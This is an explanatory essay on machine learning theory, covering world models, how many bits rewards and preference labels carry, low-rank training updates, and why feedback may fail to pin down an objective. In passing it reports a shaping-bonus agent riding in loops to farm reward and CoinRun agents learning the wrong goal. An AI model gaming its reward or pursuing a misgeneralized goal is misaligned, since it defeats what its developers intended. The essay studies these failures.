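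Vafa and colleagues saw a cruder example in the board game Othello. They took models trained to predict moves and retrained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had discs in the wrong places, yet they allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The models seemed to have kept mainly the information needed to predict the next token.

### Cause and correlation

Two world models can also make the same predictions about every observation but differ in what causes what. Suppose a log records whether two lamps, A and B, are on each evening. Each is on half the time, and they match on 90% of evenings. In one world model, A is switched at random and B usually copies it, while in the other the roles are reversed. Both models give every entry in the log the same probability, so their losses are equal however long the log is.

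Now somebody switches off lamp A by hand. If B copies A, B will be off 90% of the time. If A copies B, B will still be on half the time. A system that only predicts the log has no evidence about which will happen, and its prediction errors on the log can't correct a wrong guess.

Language models can learn more about causes than this example suggests, because people write about their experiments. To predict the words that follow "we unplugged lamp A, and lamp B", a model has to learn which lamp controls the other. An agent such as Dreamer can run its own experiments, since its dynamics model takes the agent's action as an input and learns what follows from it.

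Even an agent's own experience may leave some causal questions open. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider two features of an environment that change together within a single time step. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next are nearly always consistent with either feature influencing the other. An agent can use those probabilities to plan perfectly for any goal in that environment without knowing which feature influences which. It needs that knowledge when the environment itself changes, for example when somebody cuts a wire between two lamps. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

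### Accurate on average, wrong at the decision

The usual loss for a dynamics model gives common situations more weight than rare ones, regardless of how much each matters to the task. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the resulting problem. Designers train the dynamics model to make the observed data likely, then use it to maximise a reward that played no part in its training. A model that fits the data better does not necessarily lead to better control. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model's accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen using it.

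Suppose a delivery robot can take a short footbridge or a long road. One dynamics model slightly misjudges the robot's speed at every step, so the robot arrives a little late. Another is exactly right at 999 steps out of 1,000 but predicts that a rotten plank on the bridge will hold, so the robot falls through. The second model may well have the lower average error, even though its mistake has the worse consequence.

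Planning can make such errors matter more. A planner picks the route that looks best out of many, so it tends to favour places where the dynamics model is too optimistic. After the fall, training on the new observation can correct the robot's belief about the plank. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because a robot that wrongly expects a sound bridge to collapse takes the road every day and never sees evidence that it was wrong. Dreamer partly counters this by giving its actor a small incentive to vary its actions.

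*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the dynamics model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on expected reward. The model learns to produce realistic transitions, while the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions are unrealistic. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), an agent with one task can often tolerate a mismatch between the model's objective and the policy's, because its model only has to be accurate where its policy goes. When the environment changes, the agent may depend on parts of the model that it had little reason to get right.

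### What success at many goals implies

A bad enough world model should make an agent fail at something. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, it must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however it was trained.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that each state can be reached from every other, and that the rules don't change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching the charger, then the door, then the desk, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

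Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and about 0.0105 if it can handle 5,001.

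In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a lever opens a door. Before the first pull, the agent must commit to aiming for the door to open either at most 60 times in 100 pulls or more than 60 times. A competent agent will usually pick the more likely outcome. By repeating the choice with different thresholds, the observer can work out the probability from the agent's choices alone.

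The theorem also applies to an agent trained only on rewards, with no dynamics model in its design. If that agent becomes competent at enough long-horizon goals, its policy contains the information in a world model. Rewards that cover a wide enough range of goals can therefore determine an agent's beliefs about its environment, as dense predictive signals can. The theorem does not establish how many rewards this would take, or whether training on them would ever produce such a competent agent.

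In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sub-goals an agent could handle, as the formula suggests.

The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that always pursues the same goal, like the one in CoinRun. A separate theorem shows that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities. The guarantee is also loose for rare events. With 51 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability of 0.001 can be off by almost 0.007, nearly seven times the probability itself. The original proof also requires the agent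 to observe its entire environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that don't.

The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given and assumes the agent pursues them competently. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the reverse problem of inferring what an agent wants from how it behaves. Richens and colleagues point out a symmetry between the two. An observer needs to see how the agent pursues several goals to recover the environment completely, and needs to see the agent's best behaviour in several environments to recover its reward completely.

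## How many bits rewards and preference labels carry

The quantity thesis is that rewards and preference labels contain too little information to determine a goal. Testing it requires measuring information, usually in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Learning that something with probability $p$ has happened provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a one-in-eight event provides three. The next-token loss is the same quantity when computed with a base-2 logarithm, and a loss of 6.9 in natural logarithms is about 10 bits.

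### Synapses, seconds and a cake

In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, Hinton (2005) considered whether people owe their ability to see mainly to millions of generations of evolution or to a few hundred million seconds of visual experience. He called evolution's signal an information bottleneck because it is a single number per organism, its fitness. He estimated that gradients computed from visual input could provide millions of bits per second, and he suspected that evolution mostly supplied a learning algorithm able to use them. Fitness in this argument has the same form as an outcome reward for an episode that lasts the organism's whole life.

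A year later, Hinton (2006) made a similar point about labels in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, while its label picks out one of ten digits and so provides at most 3.3 bits. Hinton first trained a network to model the images without labels, then used the labels to adjust it slightly, so the images determined most of the features it detected. Its error rate was about 1.12%, compared with 1.6% for the best published network trained on labels from the start.

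The usually quoted version of the argument divides the number of synapses in the brain by the number of seconds in a human life. In his 2014 slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton puts these at $10^{14}$ and $10^9$, which leaves 100,000 synapses to set each second. He gave the same two figures in a Reddit question-and-answer session, reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), and argued that people must do a lot of learning without labels because only perception could supply so many constraints so quickly.

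The division doesn't prove that a brain needs one constraint per synapse. In a later conversation published by AIhub, Hinton used a similar ratio to defend networks with far more parameters than training examples. He compared about ten billion eye fixations in a lifetime with 100 trillion synapses, or 10,000 synapses per fixation, and described training a digit recogniser with the same ratio of parameters to examples. He said such networks work because training stops early.

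Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, added rewards to the comparison at the NIPS conference in 2016. Synced, an AI news site, quotes him describing intelligence as a cake, where unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. According to the slides of LeCun (2017), a machine gets millions of bits per sample when it predicts parts of its own input, between 10 and 10,000 when it predicts human labels, and "a few bits for some samples" when it predicts a reward. The slides of LeCun (2019) instead call the bulk of the cake "self-supervised" learning, the family that includes next-token prediction.

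Researchers at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, according to Synced (2019), and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture in a 2017 talk. He supported its point with hindsight experience replay, a method that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever it did reach, so that one episode can provide several rewards.

LeCun's figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A video frame contains millions of bits as a file, but most of its pixels are easy to predict from the previous frame, and LeCun warns in the 2017 slides that the bits from prediction are "unreliable".

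### What one token and one verdict can carry

The comparison becomes exact in a toy case where a question has one right answer, a single token. The model gives this token with probability $p$, its *pass rate* on the question.

If training reveals the right token, as pretraining does, the model gets $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a verifier only marks the model's guess, a pass provides $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail provides $-\log_2(1-p)$. Passes happen a fraction $p$ of the time, so the average is

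$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

This quantity is the *entropy* of the verdict. Its maximum is one bit, at $p = 1/2$, so a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit on average. The last column below gives the chance that eight attempts at the same question include at least one pass and one fail. If all eight get the same verdict, the rewards produce no update in GRPO, which compares attempts within a group.

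| Pass rate | Bits from revealing the right token | Average bits from a pass/fail verdict | Groups of eight with both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 0.008% |
| 1/100 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 99.2% |
| 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |

The top row describes an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A wrong guess eliminates only one of them, and the model would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right token at least once. A correct guess would provide 16.6 bits, as many as revealing the token, but pretraining reveals the token on the first try. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks therefore depends on a starting model that already succeeds some of the time, and developers choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for it.

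A rating on a finer scale can carry more bits. A rating from 1 to 7 can carry up to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, and rating individual steps would add more.

The ceiling can also be explained without averages. If the starting network, the prompts and the random numbers used for sampling are all fixed, only the verdicts can vary. There are $2^N$ possible sequences of $N$ pass/fail verdicts, so training can end in at most $2^N$ different networks. Twenty verdicts allow about a million networks, but verdicts that would be the same under every candidate objective can't distinguish between those objectives.

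### Why a verdict never beats a label

In the table's last row, the verdict appears to provide three times as much information as the revealed token. Popular explanations of reinforcement learning sometimes wrongly conclude from such figures that rewards become the more informative signal once a model is right more than half the time.

The label carries 0.15 bits when the right answer is the one the model gave a probability of 0.9. The 0.47 bits are an average over both verdicts, including the one time in ten when the model is wrong. A fair comparison averages each signal over its possible outcomes, because when the model's top answer is wrong, the label is at least as surprising as the fail.

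Say that a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that these probabilities are well calibrated. Revealing the right answer provides, on average,

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.5} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.3} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.2} \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

If the model guesses its most probable answer and is told whether it is correct, it receives $H(0.5) = 1$ bit. If it samples its guess from the same three probabilities, as it would in reinforcement learning, it receives 0.91 bits on average.

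No choice of probabilities can reverse the order, because anyone who knows the right answer and the guess can work out the verdict. The label includes everything in the verdict. When the guess is wrong, it also shows which of the remaining answers was right. If $Y$ is the right answer and $j$ is the guess,

$$H(Y) = H(p_j) + (1 - p_j)\, H(Y \mid Y \neq j)$$

In the example, the extra term is half of 0.97 bits, which is the difference between 1 and 1.49. The term is zero when there are only two possible answers, because a fail on one then shows that the other is correct.

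The proof works only if the label determines the verdict. A programming task may have thousands of correct solutions, and one sample solution doesn't show whether a very different program also works. Running the tests on that program can then provide a bit that the sample solution doesn't.

### Totals for whole training runs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates the difference for real systems in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Identifying one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 after accounting for how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits of information per token remain.

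For reinforcement learning, he starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. One verdict per attempt of that length is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For long software tasks, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. Dividing his 3 bits by these figures gives a ratio between 30,000 and 3 million.

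The ratio can change during a single run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, learned to think for longer, and its answers grew from about 500 tokens to roughly 9,000. The most information a verdict could provide therefore fell from 0.002 bits per token to 0.0001.

Thinking Machines estimated how much information rewards supplied in two full training runs, allowing one bit per attempt. In its own run, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, for a total of about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million bits.

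At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, the MATH run offered as much information as 107,000 tokens of text, or one novel. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got the equivalent of about 17 novels. Ord estimates that GPT-4's pretraining used around $10^{13}$ tokens, which at 3 bits each carry more than five million times as much information as DeepSeek-R1-Zero got.

Even these small totals for rewards are upper limits, because a verdict carries a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model in the MATH run had passed nine in ten attempts throughout, its 320,000 verdicts would have carried about 150,000 bits.

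Ord's figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and it may learn less from either signal. Developers can give partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters to almost nothing. He concedes that the comparison may therefore matter much less than it first seems to.

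Ord guesses that a model gains a narrower range of abilities when its training provides little information. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers subjects as varied as fashion advice and the Ming dynasty, so models improve in areas that nobody was targeting. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned improvements as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. If he is right, a reward might firmly determine a model's behaviour on the tasks it covers but barely constrain it elsewhere.

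### Preference labels and noisy judges

A preference label also records a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit. The limit is lower in practice because judges disagree. The InstructGPT team reported that its labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

To turn this into bits, assume that one answer in each pair is really better, and that every judge picks the wrong one with the same probability $e$, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

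$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

The solution below one half is $e \approx 0.16$. A label that is wrong 16% of the time leaves $H(0.16) \approx 0.64$ bits of doubt about which answer is better. The doubt was one bit before the label, so the label provides about 0.36 bits.

The 0.36-bit estimate depends on its assumptions. Suppose instead that the judges always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, where the two answers are equally good. They would still agree 73% of the time, but each label on a clear pair would carry a full bit and each label on the rest would carry none. The average would be 0.46 bits if one could tell which pairs were clear. The assumption that judges err independently is more doubtful. If all the judges like flattery, they will agree on the flattering answer, and their shared mistake will raise their estimated accuracy. The 0.36 bits are therefore better understood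 as information about what the judges have in common.

Counting each pair as one bit can also overstate the total information. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team split every ranking into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but they can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, comparing A with C adds no information. InstructGPT's reward model used rankings for about 33,000 prompts, which contained at most 610,000 bits, or less than 80 kilobytes, before accounting for noise.

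A label carries even less information when the reward model can already predict it. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points above the other, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer an 88% chance of being preferred, and the judge's choice then carries 0.53 bits on average. Developers who want more information from each label have to find pairs of answers that the reward model scores about equally.

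### How small an update can be

If a training run offers only 320,000 bits, a network shouldn't need to change billions of parameters to store what it learns. Thinking Machines tested this prediction with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. The method freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the original model and trains a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The *rank* is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. At rank 1, $A$ and $B$ are each a single list of numbers, so correcting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a rank-1 correction to every matrix has about 3 million parameters.

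In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, training a rank-1 correction reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter. A larger test with a different model gave nearly identical learning curves for the two methods, and the models trained with small corrections learned to backtrack and check their work, as the fully trained ones did. In supervised training on large sets of example answers, low-rank corrections matched full training at first and then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

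This is what we would expect from the bit count. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a popular training library, now recommends small ranks for reinforcement learning on the same grounds. *Tina*, a family of small reasoning models built with LoRA, also fits the pattern, with reported results that match or beat those of other reinforcement-learning models built on the same base. But 3 million parameters are still far more than are needed for 320,000 bits, so these experiments don't show how few would be enough.

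Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the correction from directions that are already prominent in the original matrix, mixed by fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers that sets how much of each mixture to add, and many matrices can share the same list. With 13 trained numbers, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 91% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and with 120 it answered 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes.

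The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain. The paper's text gives the untrained model a score of 76%, but its results table lists 76.0% for a smaller model and 88.2% for this one. The table takes its baselines from another study, which may have prompted the models differently. If 88.2% is the right baseline, the 13 numbers raised the score by about three points, and supervised training lowered it.

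The results on harder problems are easier to interpret. Across six benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, the version with 13 trained parameters 50.1%, and the fully trained version 55.2%. Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 gave 87%.

Each of the 13 numbers occupies 16 bits, so the whole update fits into 208 bits. The GSM8K run produced 90,000 verdicts, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. The final model can contain at most 208 bits of information from those verdicts. Everything else in it came from pretraining and earlier tuning, or from random numbers chosen before the run began.

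Morris and colleagues suggest why training on rewards works so well even when the update to the model is tiny. With $k$ attempts at a prompt, the rewards provide at most $k \cdot H(p)$ bits, but those bits help separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Features of an answer that help it succeed tend to occur with high rewards, so their effects add up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A worked solution doesn't show which features matter, so the model is trained to copy the choice of method and the choice of the word "therefore" equally, and a tiny update doesn't have the capacity to store both.

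They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment can't separate it from other explanations. The worked solutions came from the dataset, not the model, so supervised training may also have trained the model to write in an unfamiliar style. Qwen models needed smaller updates than Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, part of the apparent gain in reasoning from training 13 numbers comes from what Qwen had already learned.

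### Why so few bits can change so much

Rewards often change a model's behaviour faster than the bit totals suggest. Developers sometimes see clear gains within ten training steps. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch size, ten steps contain 5,120 verdicts, which carry at most 5,120 bits. A few pages of ordinary text provide about as much, and one wouldn't expect so little text to have much effect on a large model.

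One conjecture is that reward bits make up for their small number by being relevant to the task. On this account, pretraining pushes a model towards thousands of small improvements at once, and its progress on any single skill is soon obscured by noise from the others. A reward keeps training the same task, so its updates accumulate. Something similar seems to happen when developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, which makes the updates less noisy. The loss often drops sharply within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Nobody has yet measured how much of the speed of reinforcement learning this conjecture explains.

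The usual evidence for the conjecture is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers helps less than reinforcement learning does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote the tokens in those answers itself, so the only outside information it gets is which answers passed.

The two updates are identical on fresh answers if the advantage is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Reinforcement learning usually does better because it also makes failed answers less likely, compares attempts with a baseline, and keeps generating new answers as the model changes. The experiment compares two ways of using the same verdicts, so it provides little evidence about the value of bits from text that somebody else wrote.

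A simpler part of the explanation is that the starting model is already close to the target behavior. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, keeping only its successful attempts makes each of them eight times as likely, a shift of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. For a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the shift is 16.6 bits, and training would need an average of 100,000 attempts to get one success to reinforce.

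The verdicts can also select a behaviour without describing it. A model may have learned from text how to check its arithmetic, yet do so in only one answer out of ten. If checked answers pass more often, a few hundred verdicts can make checking routine. Specifying how to check arithmetic would take far more information, but pretraining has already supplied it. Agents that learn video games from scratch start without such information and can need millions of attempts.

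The same reasoning strengthens the earlier objection to the quantity thesis, which was that very little feedback may be enough to direct a model towards a concept it already has.

### Bits offered, absorbed and usable

The bounds so far concern bits *offered*, the most information a signal could give a learner. A learner may *absorb* only some of those bits, and for predictive signals we can measure how many.

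If a sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, they can both train on each token of a long text as soon as it arrives. With a good code, sending the next token takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives it. Sending the whole text then takes as many bits as the sum of the losses during training, which is the area under the loss curve. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this kind of code to measure how well deep networks compress their data.

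Now suppose that both people had the finished model from the start. The text would be cheaper to send, and the saving is a measure of what the model absorbed:

$$\text{bits absorbed} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( L_i - L_{\text{final}} \right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss in bits on token $i$ when it first appeared in training, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on text of the same kind.

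Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 11 bits per token to 3 over the first billion tokens, then stays at 3 for another nine billion. Sending the text takes 34 billion bits using the model as it trains, and would take 30 billion using the finished model. The model has therefore absorbed about 4 billion bits, all from the first billion tokens. Its loss is still 3 bits on each later token, but it learns nothing more from them.

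The contrast is less stark in practice because real loss curves keep falling, though ever more slowly. But much of the loss that remains late in pretraining comes from things no reader could predict, such as a stranger's favourite colour in a forum post. The 3 bits per token in Ord's comparison include this unpredictable part. The ratio of bits learned from text to bits learned from rewards could therefore be well below the ratio of bits available from each.

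As a check, Ord compares his figure with GPT-4's size. He assumes about $10^{12}$ parameters of roughly 30 bits each, which comes to 3 bits of storage per training token, and finds the match surprisingly close. But the size of the weights only sets an upper limit on how much information they hold, and the LoRA results show that a model can have far more capacity than a phase of training uses.

The area method doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because a policy doesn't predict its own rewards and so has no loss curve for them. The size of the update gives a cruder limit on how many bits training can add, such as 208 bits in TinyLoRA.

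The bits a model absorbs may also differ in how much regularity they capture. *Epiplexity*, a measure introduced in 2026, separates the structure in data from what looks random to a learner with limited computing time. It is based on the program that runs within the time limit and gives the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of the data encoded with its help. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the length of the encoded data counts as noise.

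A million random digits contain 3.3 million bits, but no program can compress them, so their epiplexity is close to zero. A million digits of multiplication tables seem to contain just as much information to a learner that can't multiply. They also have little epiplexity, because a short program can generate them all, although the multiplication rule is useful far beyond the tables. A large collection of novels and textbooks has much more epiplexity, because predicting it well takes a long program that encodes grammar, facts and habits of reasoning.

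None of these measures depends on what anyone wants the learner to do. They count structure in football scores the same as structure in medical advice, and a verdict provides the same number of bits whatever the grader rewards. If the verifier in Thinking Machines' experiment had passed every wrong answer and failed every right one, its first batch of verdicts would have provided the same amount of information.

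## Which objectives feedback cannot tell apart

We can't tell from the number of bits whether feedback determines an objective, because a reversed verifier supplies as many bits as a correct one. The answer depends on how much of the information is about the objective. A million rewards may contain no such information, even though ten may be enough to pick one objective out of a thousand.

### Information about the objective

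Let $G$ be a system's objective, taken from a list of candidates, and let $F$ be the feedback that the system earns in a situation $x$. The number of bits that the feedback provides about the objective is

$$I(G;F \mid x) = H(F \mid x) - H(F \mid G, x)$$

The first term is how uncertain someone is about the feedback without knowing the objective, and the second is how uncertain they are once they know it. If knowing the objective doesn't help predict the feedback, the two terms are equal, so their difference is zero.

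Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidate objectives, so identifying one takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If developers train only in situations where all 1,024 candidates lead to the same successful behaviour, every reward is known in advance and both terms are zero. A million of these rewards provide 0 bits about $G$ and eliminate no candidates. If a grader instead decides by tossing a coin, each verdict has one bit of entropy, but knowing the objective doesn't help predict it, so the verdict also provides $1 - 1 = 0$ bits about $G$.

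Suppose the developers find a situation in which half of the 1,024 candidates would pass and half would fail. The verdict provides one bit, the most that a pass/fail verdict can provide on average, and leaves 512 candidates. A second situation that splits these evenly leaves 256, and after ten such situations only one candidate remains.

A badly chosen question provides far less information. If only one candidate in 1,024 would fail, the verdict provides 0.011 bits on average, and eliminating candidates one at a time could take 1,023 questions. Noisy judges increase the number of questions by less. At 0.36 bits per label, the rough estimate for InstructGPT's labelers, identifying one of the 1,024 candidates would take at least 28 labels on average.

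These numbers describe an ideal observer who keeps a list of candidate objectives and crosses off those the feedback rules out. Gradient descent doesn't work this way, so ten well-chosen rewards wouldn't determine a network's objective in practice. But the zero applies to every learner. If all the candidates lead to the same feedback, no training method can use that feedback to choose between them, so the choice must depend on something else.

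The formula also works for beliefs, with the correct world model $W$ in place of the objective and the next observation $O$ in place of the feedback:

$$I(W;O \mid x) = H(O \mid x) - H(O \mid W, x)$$

Dropping stones from low towers reveals almost nothing about whether gravity weakens with height, however many are dropped, but a few satellite orbits reveal a lot. The asymmetry between beliefs and objectives therefore comes from how the training data happen to include cases that distinguish between the alternatives, not from the mathematics.

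Satellite manuals contain numbers that a model will get wrong if it assumes gravity is constant, and the correct numbers are already in the text. More varied text includes more of these tests of a model's beliefs, without anyone planning them. But separating two objectives requires both a situation in which they lead to different behaviour and a grader who rewards the right behaviour in that situation, and variety alone guarantees neither.

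The CoinRun training set in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had 100,000 generated levels, each with its own layout of enemies and obstacles. An agent with wrong expectations about jumping or enemies would fail in many of them. But the coin was at the end of every level, so this variety did not separate wanting the coin from wanting to reach the end. An agent that believed coins are always at the end would have been correct in training, whichever of the two it wanted.

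This contrast is a matter of degree. The taxi models trained on millions of efficient journeys still learned poor maps, because their data rarely included a wrong turn. Conversely, a varied set of user requests may happen to include one where flattery and honesty call for different answers, though a judge still has to recognise the honest one.

### From labels to a reward function

When developers rely on human judgements, two steps lie between what people want and what a trained system aims at. Developers first have to infer a reward function from labels or demonstrations, and training then has to turn that reward function into an objective inside the system. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds.

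The first step can't have a unique answer, because very different reward functions can recommend the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a large family of them. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and add a bonus for each move from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

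Here $a$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The potential must be zero in any state that ends the episode.

If the potential is minus the number of steps left to a coin and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent two steps away has a potential of −2. Its first step forward earns a bonus of $0.9 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.1$ and its second earns 1, or 0.9 after discounting, for a total of 2. An agent that steps forward, back, forward again and then onto the coin earns 1.1, −0.8, 1.1 and 1, which also total 2 after discounting. Along any route, the discounted sum adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves, except that it only subtracts the starting state's potential. The total bonus therefore depends only on where the agent started and can't change which route is best.

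Careless bonuses can change which behaviour is best. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus forever. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only such change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment.

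Potential-based shaping turns a sparse reward into a dense one, but the extra rewards carry no information about the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts from different estimates of how much each action will earn. A good potential therefore has the same effect as good initial estimates, which may help an agent find the coin sooner.

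Inferring a reward function from behaviour raises the same difficulty. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes every reward function under which a given behaviour is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. To exclude such degenerate solutions, a programmer has to add a rule for choosing between reward functions. Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also used a penalty that favours rewards in only a few states. Both rules are sensible, but the demonstrations contain no evidence for either.

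Better-chosen observations can remove some of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish *representational* ambiguity, such as the choice of scale, from *experimental* ambiguity, in which two reward functions call for different behaviour in some environment the observer hasn't seen. No observation can remove representational ambiguity, but it is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. An observer who can choose environments freely enough can remove experimental ambiguity with a small number of them, by choosing each one to separate the reward functions that remain.

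### When ambiguity is harmless

An ambiguity matters only if it affects what somebody does with the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If the same behaviour is optimal under every function in the group, the data are enough to choose behaviour, even though they don't identify the reward function.

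They then work out the groups for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. With enough comparisons between complete attempts, a learner can recover the reward up to a form of shaping, but not the rewards for events that can't be reached. If judges also compare fragments of attempts, including single steps, the learner can recover the exact reward for every possible event.

Both results assume judges who make mistakes, and those mistakes help show how strongly the judges prefer one option to another. A perfectly consistent judge who prefers cake to bread and bread to nothing reveals only that order. The same order fits a person who thinks bread is nearly as good as cake and a person who thinks it is nearly worthless, yet they would disagree about whether to swap the bread for an even chance of cake or nothing. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose cake over bread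 more often the bigger the gap between the two scores, so their error rate reveals the size of the gap. Real judges don't follow the formula exactly, and labels are limited, so this is an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal.

Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants the best behaviour as long as the environment stays the same, but it can become harmful when the environment changes. For example, suppose a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability. The button has an average value of 5 whether the reward is 10 for A and 0 for B, or 0 for A and 10 for B. Someone who observes only how much an agent values pressing the button can't tell these two reward functions apart. If a repair makes the button lead to room A 90% of the time, its value becomes 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second.

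| Change to the reward function | Best behaviour in the same environment | Best behaviour if the environment's rules change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Add potential-based shaping | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Move reward between an action's possible outcomes, keeping the average | Unchanged | May change |
| Alter the reward for an impossible event | Unchanged | May change if the event becomes possible |

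Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be severe when an environment's rules change. For a broad class of data, wherever the new rules differ from the old ones, any choice of values for the available actions is consistent with some reward function that fits all the data. The theorem relies on rewards that can depend on where an action leads, and it establishes only that such a reward function exists. A learning algorithm might well avoid that function because of sensible built-in tendencies, but the data would not rule it out.

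### Wishes and mistakes

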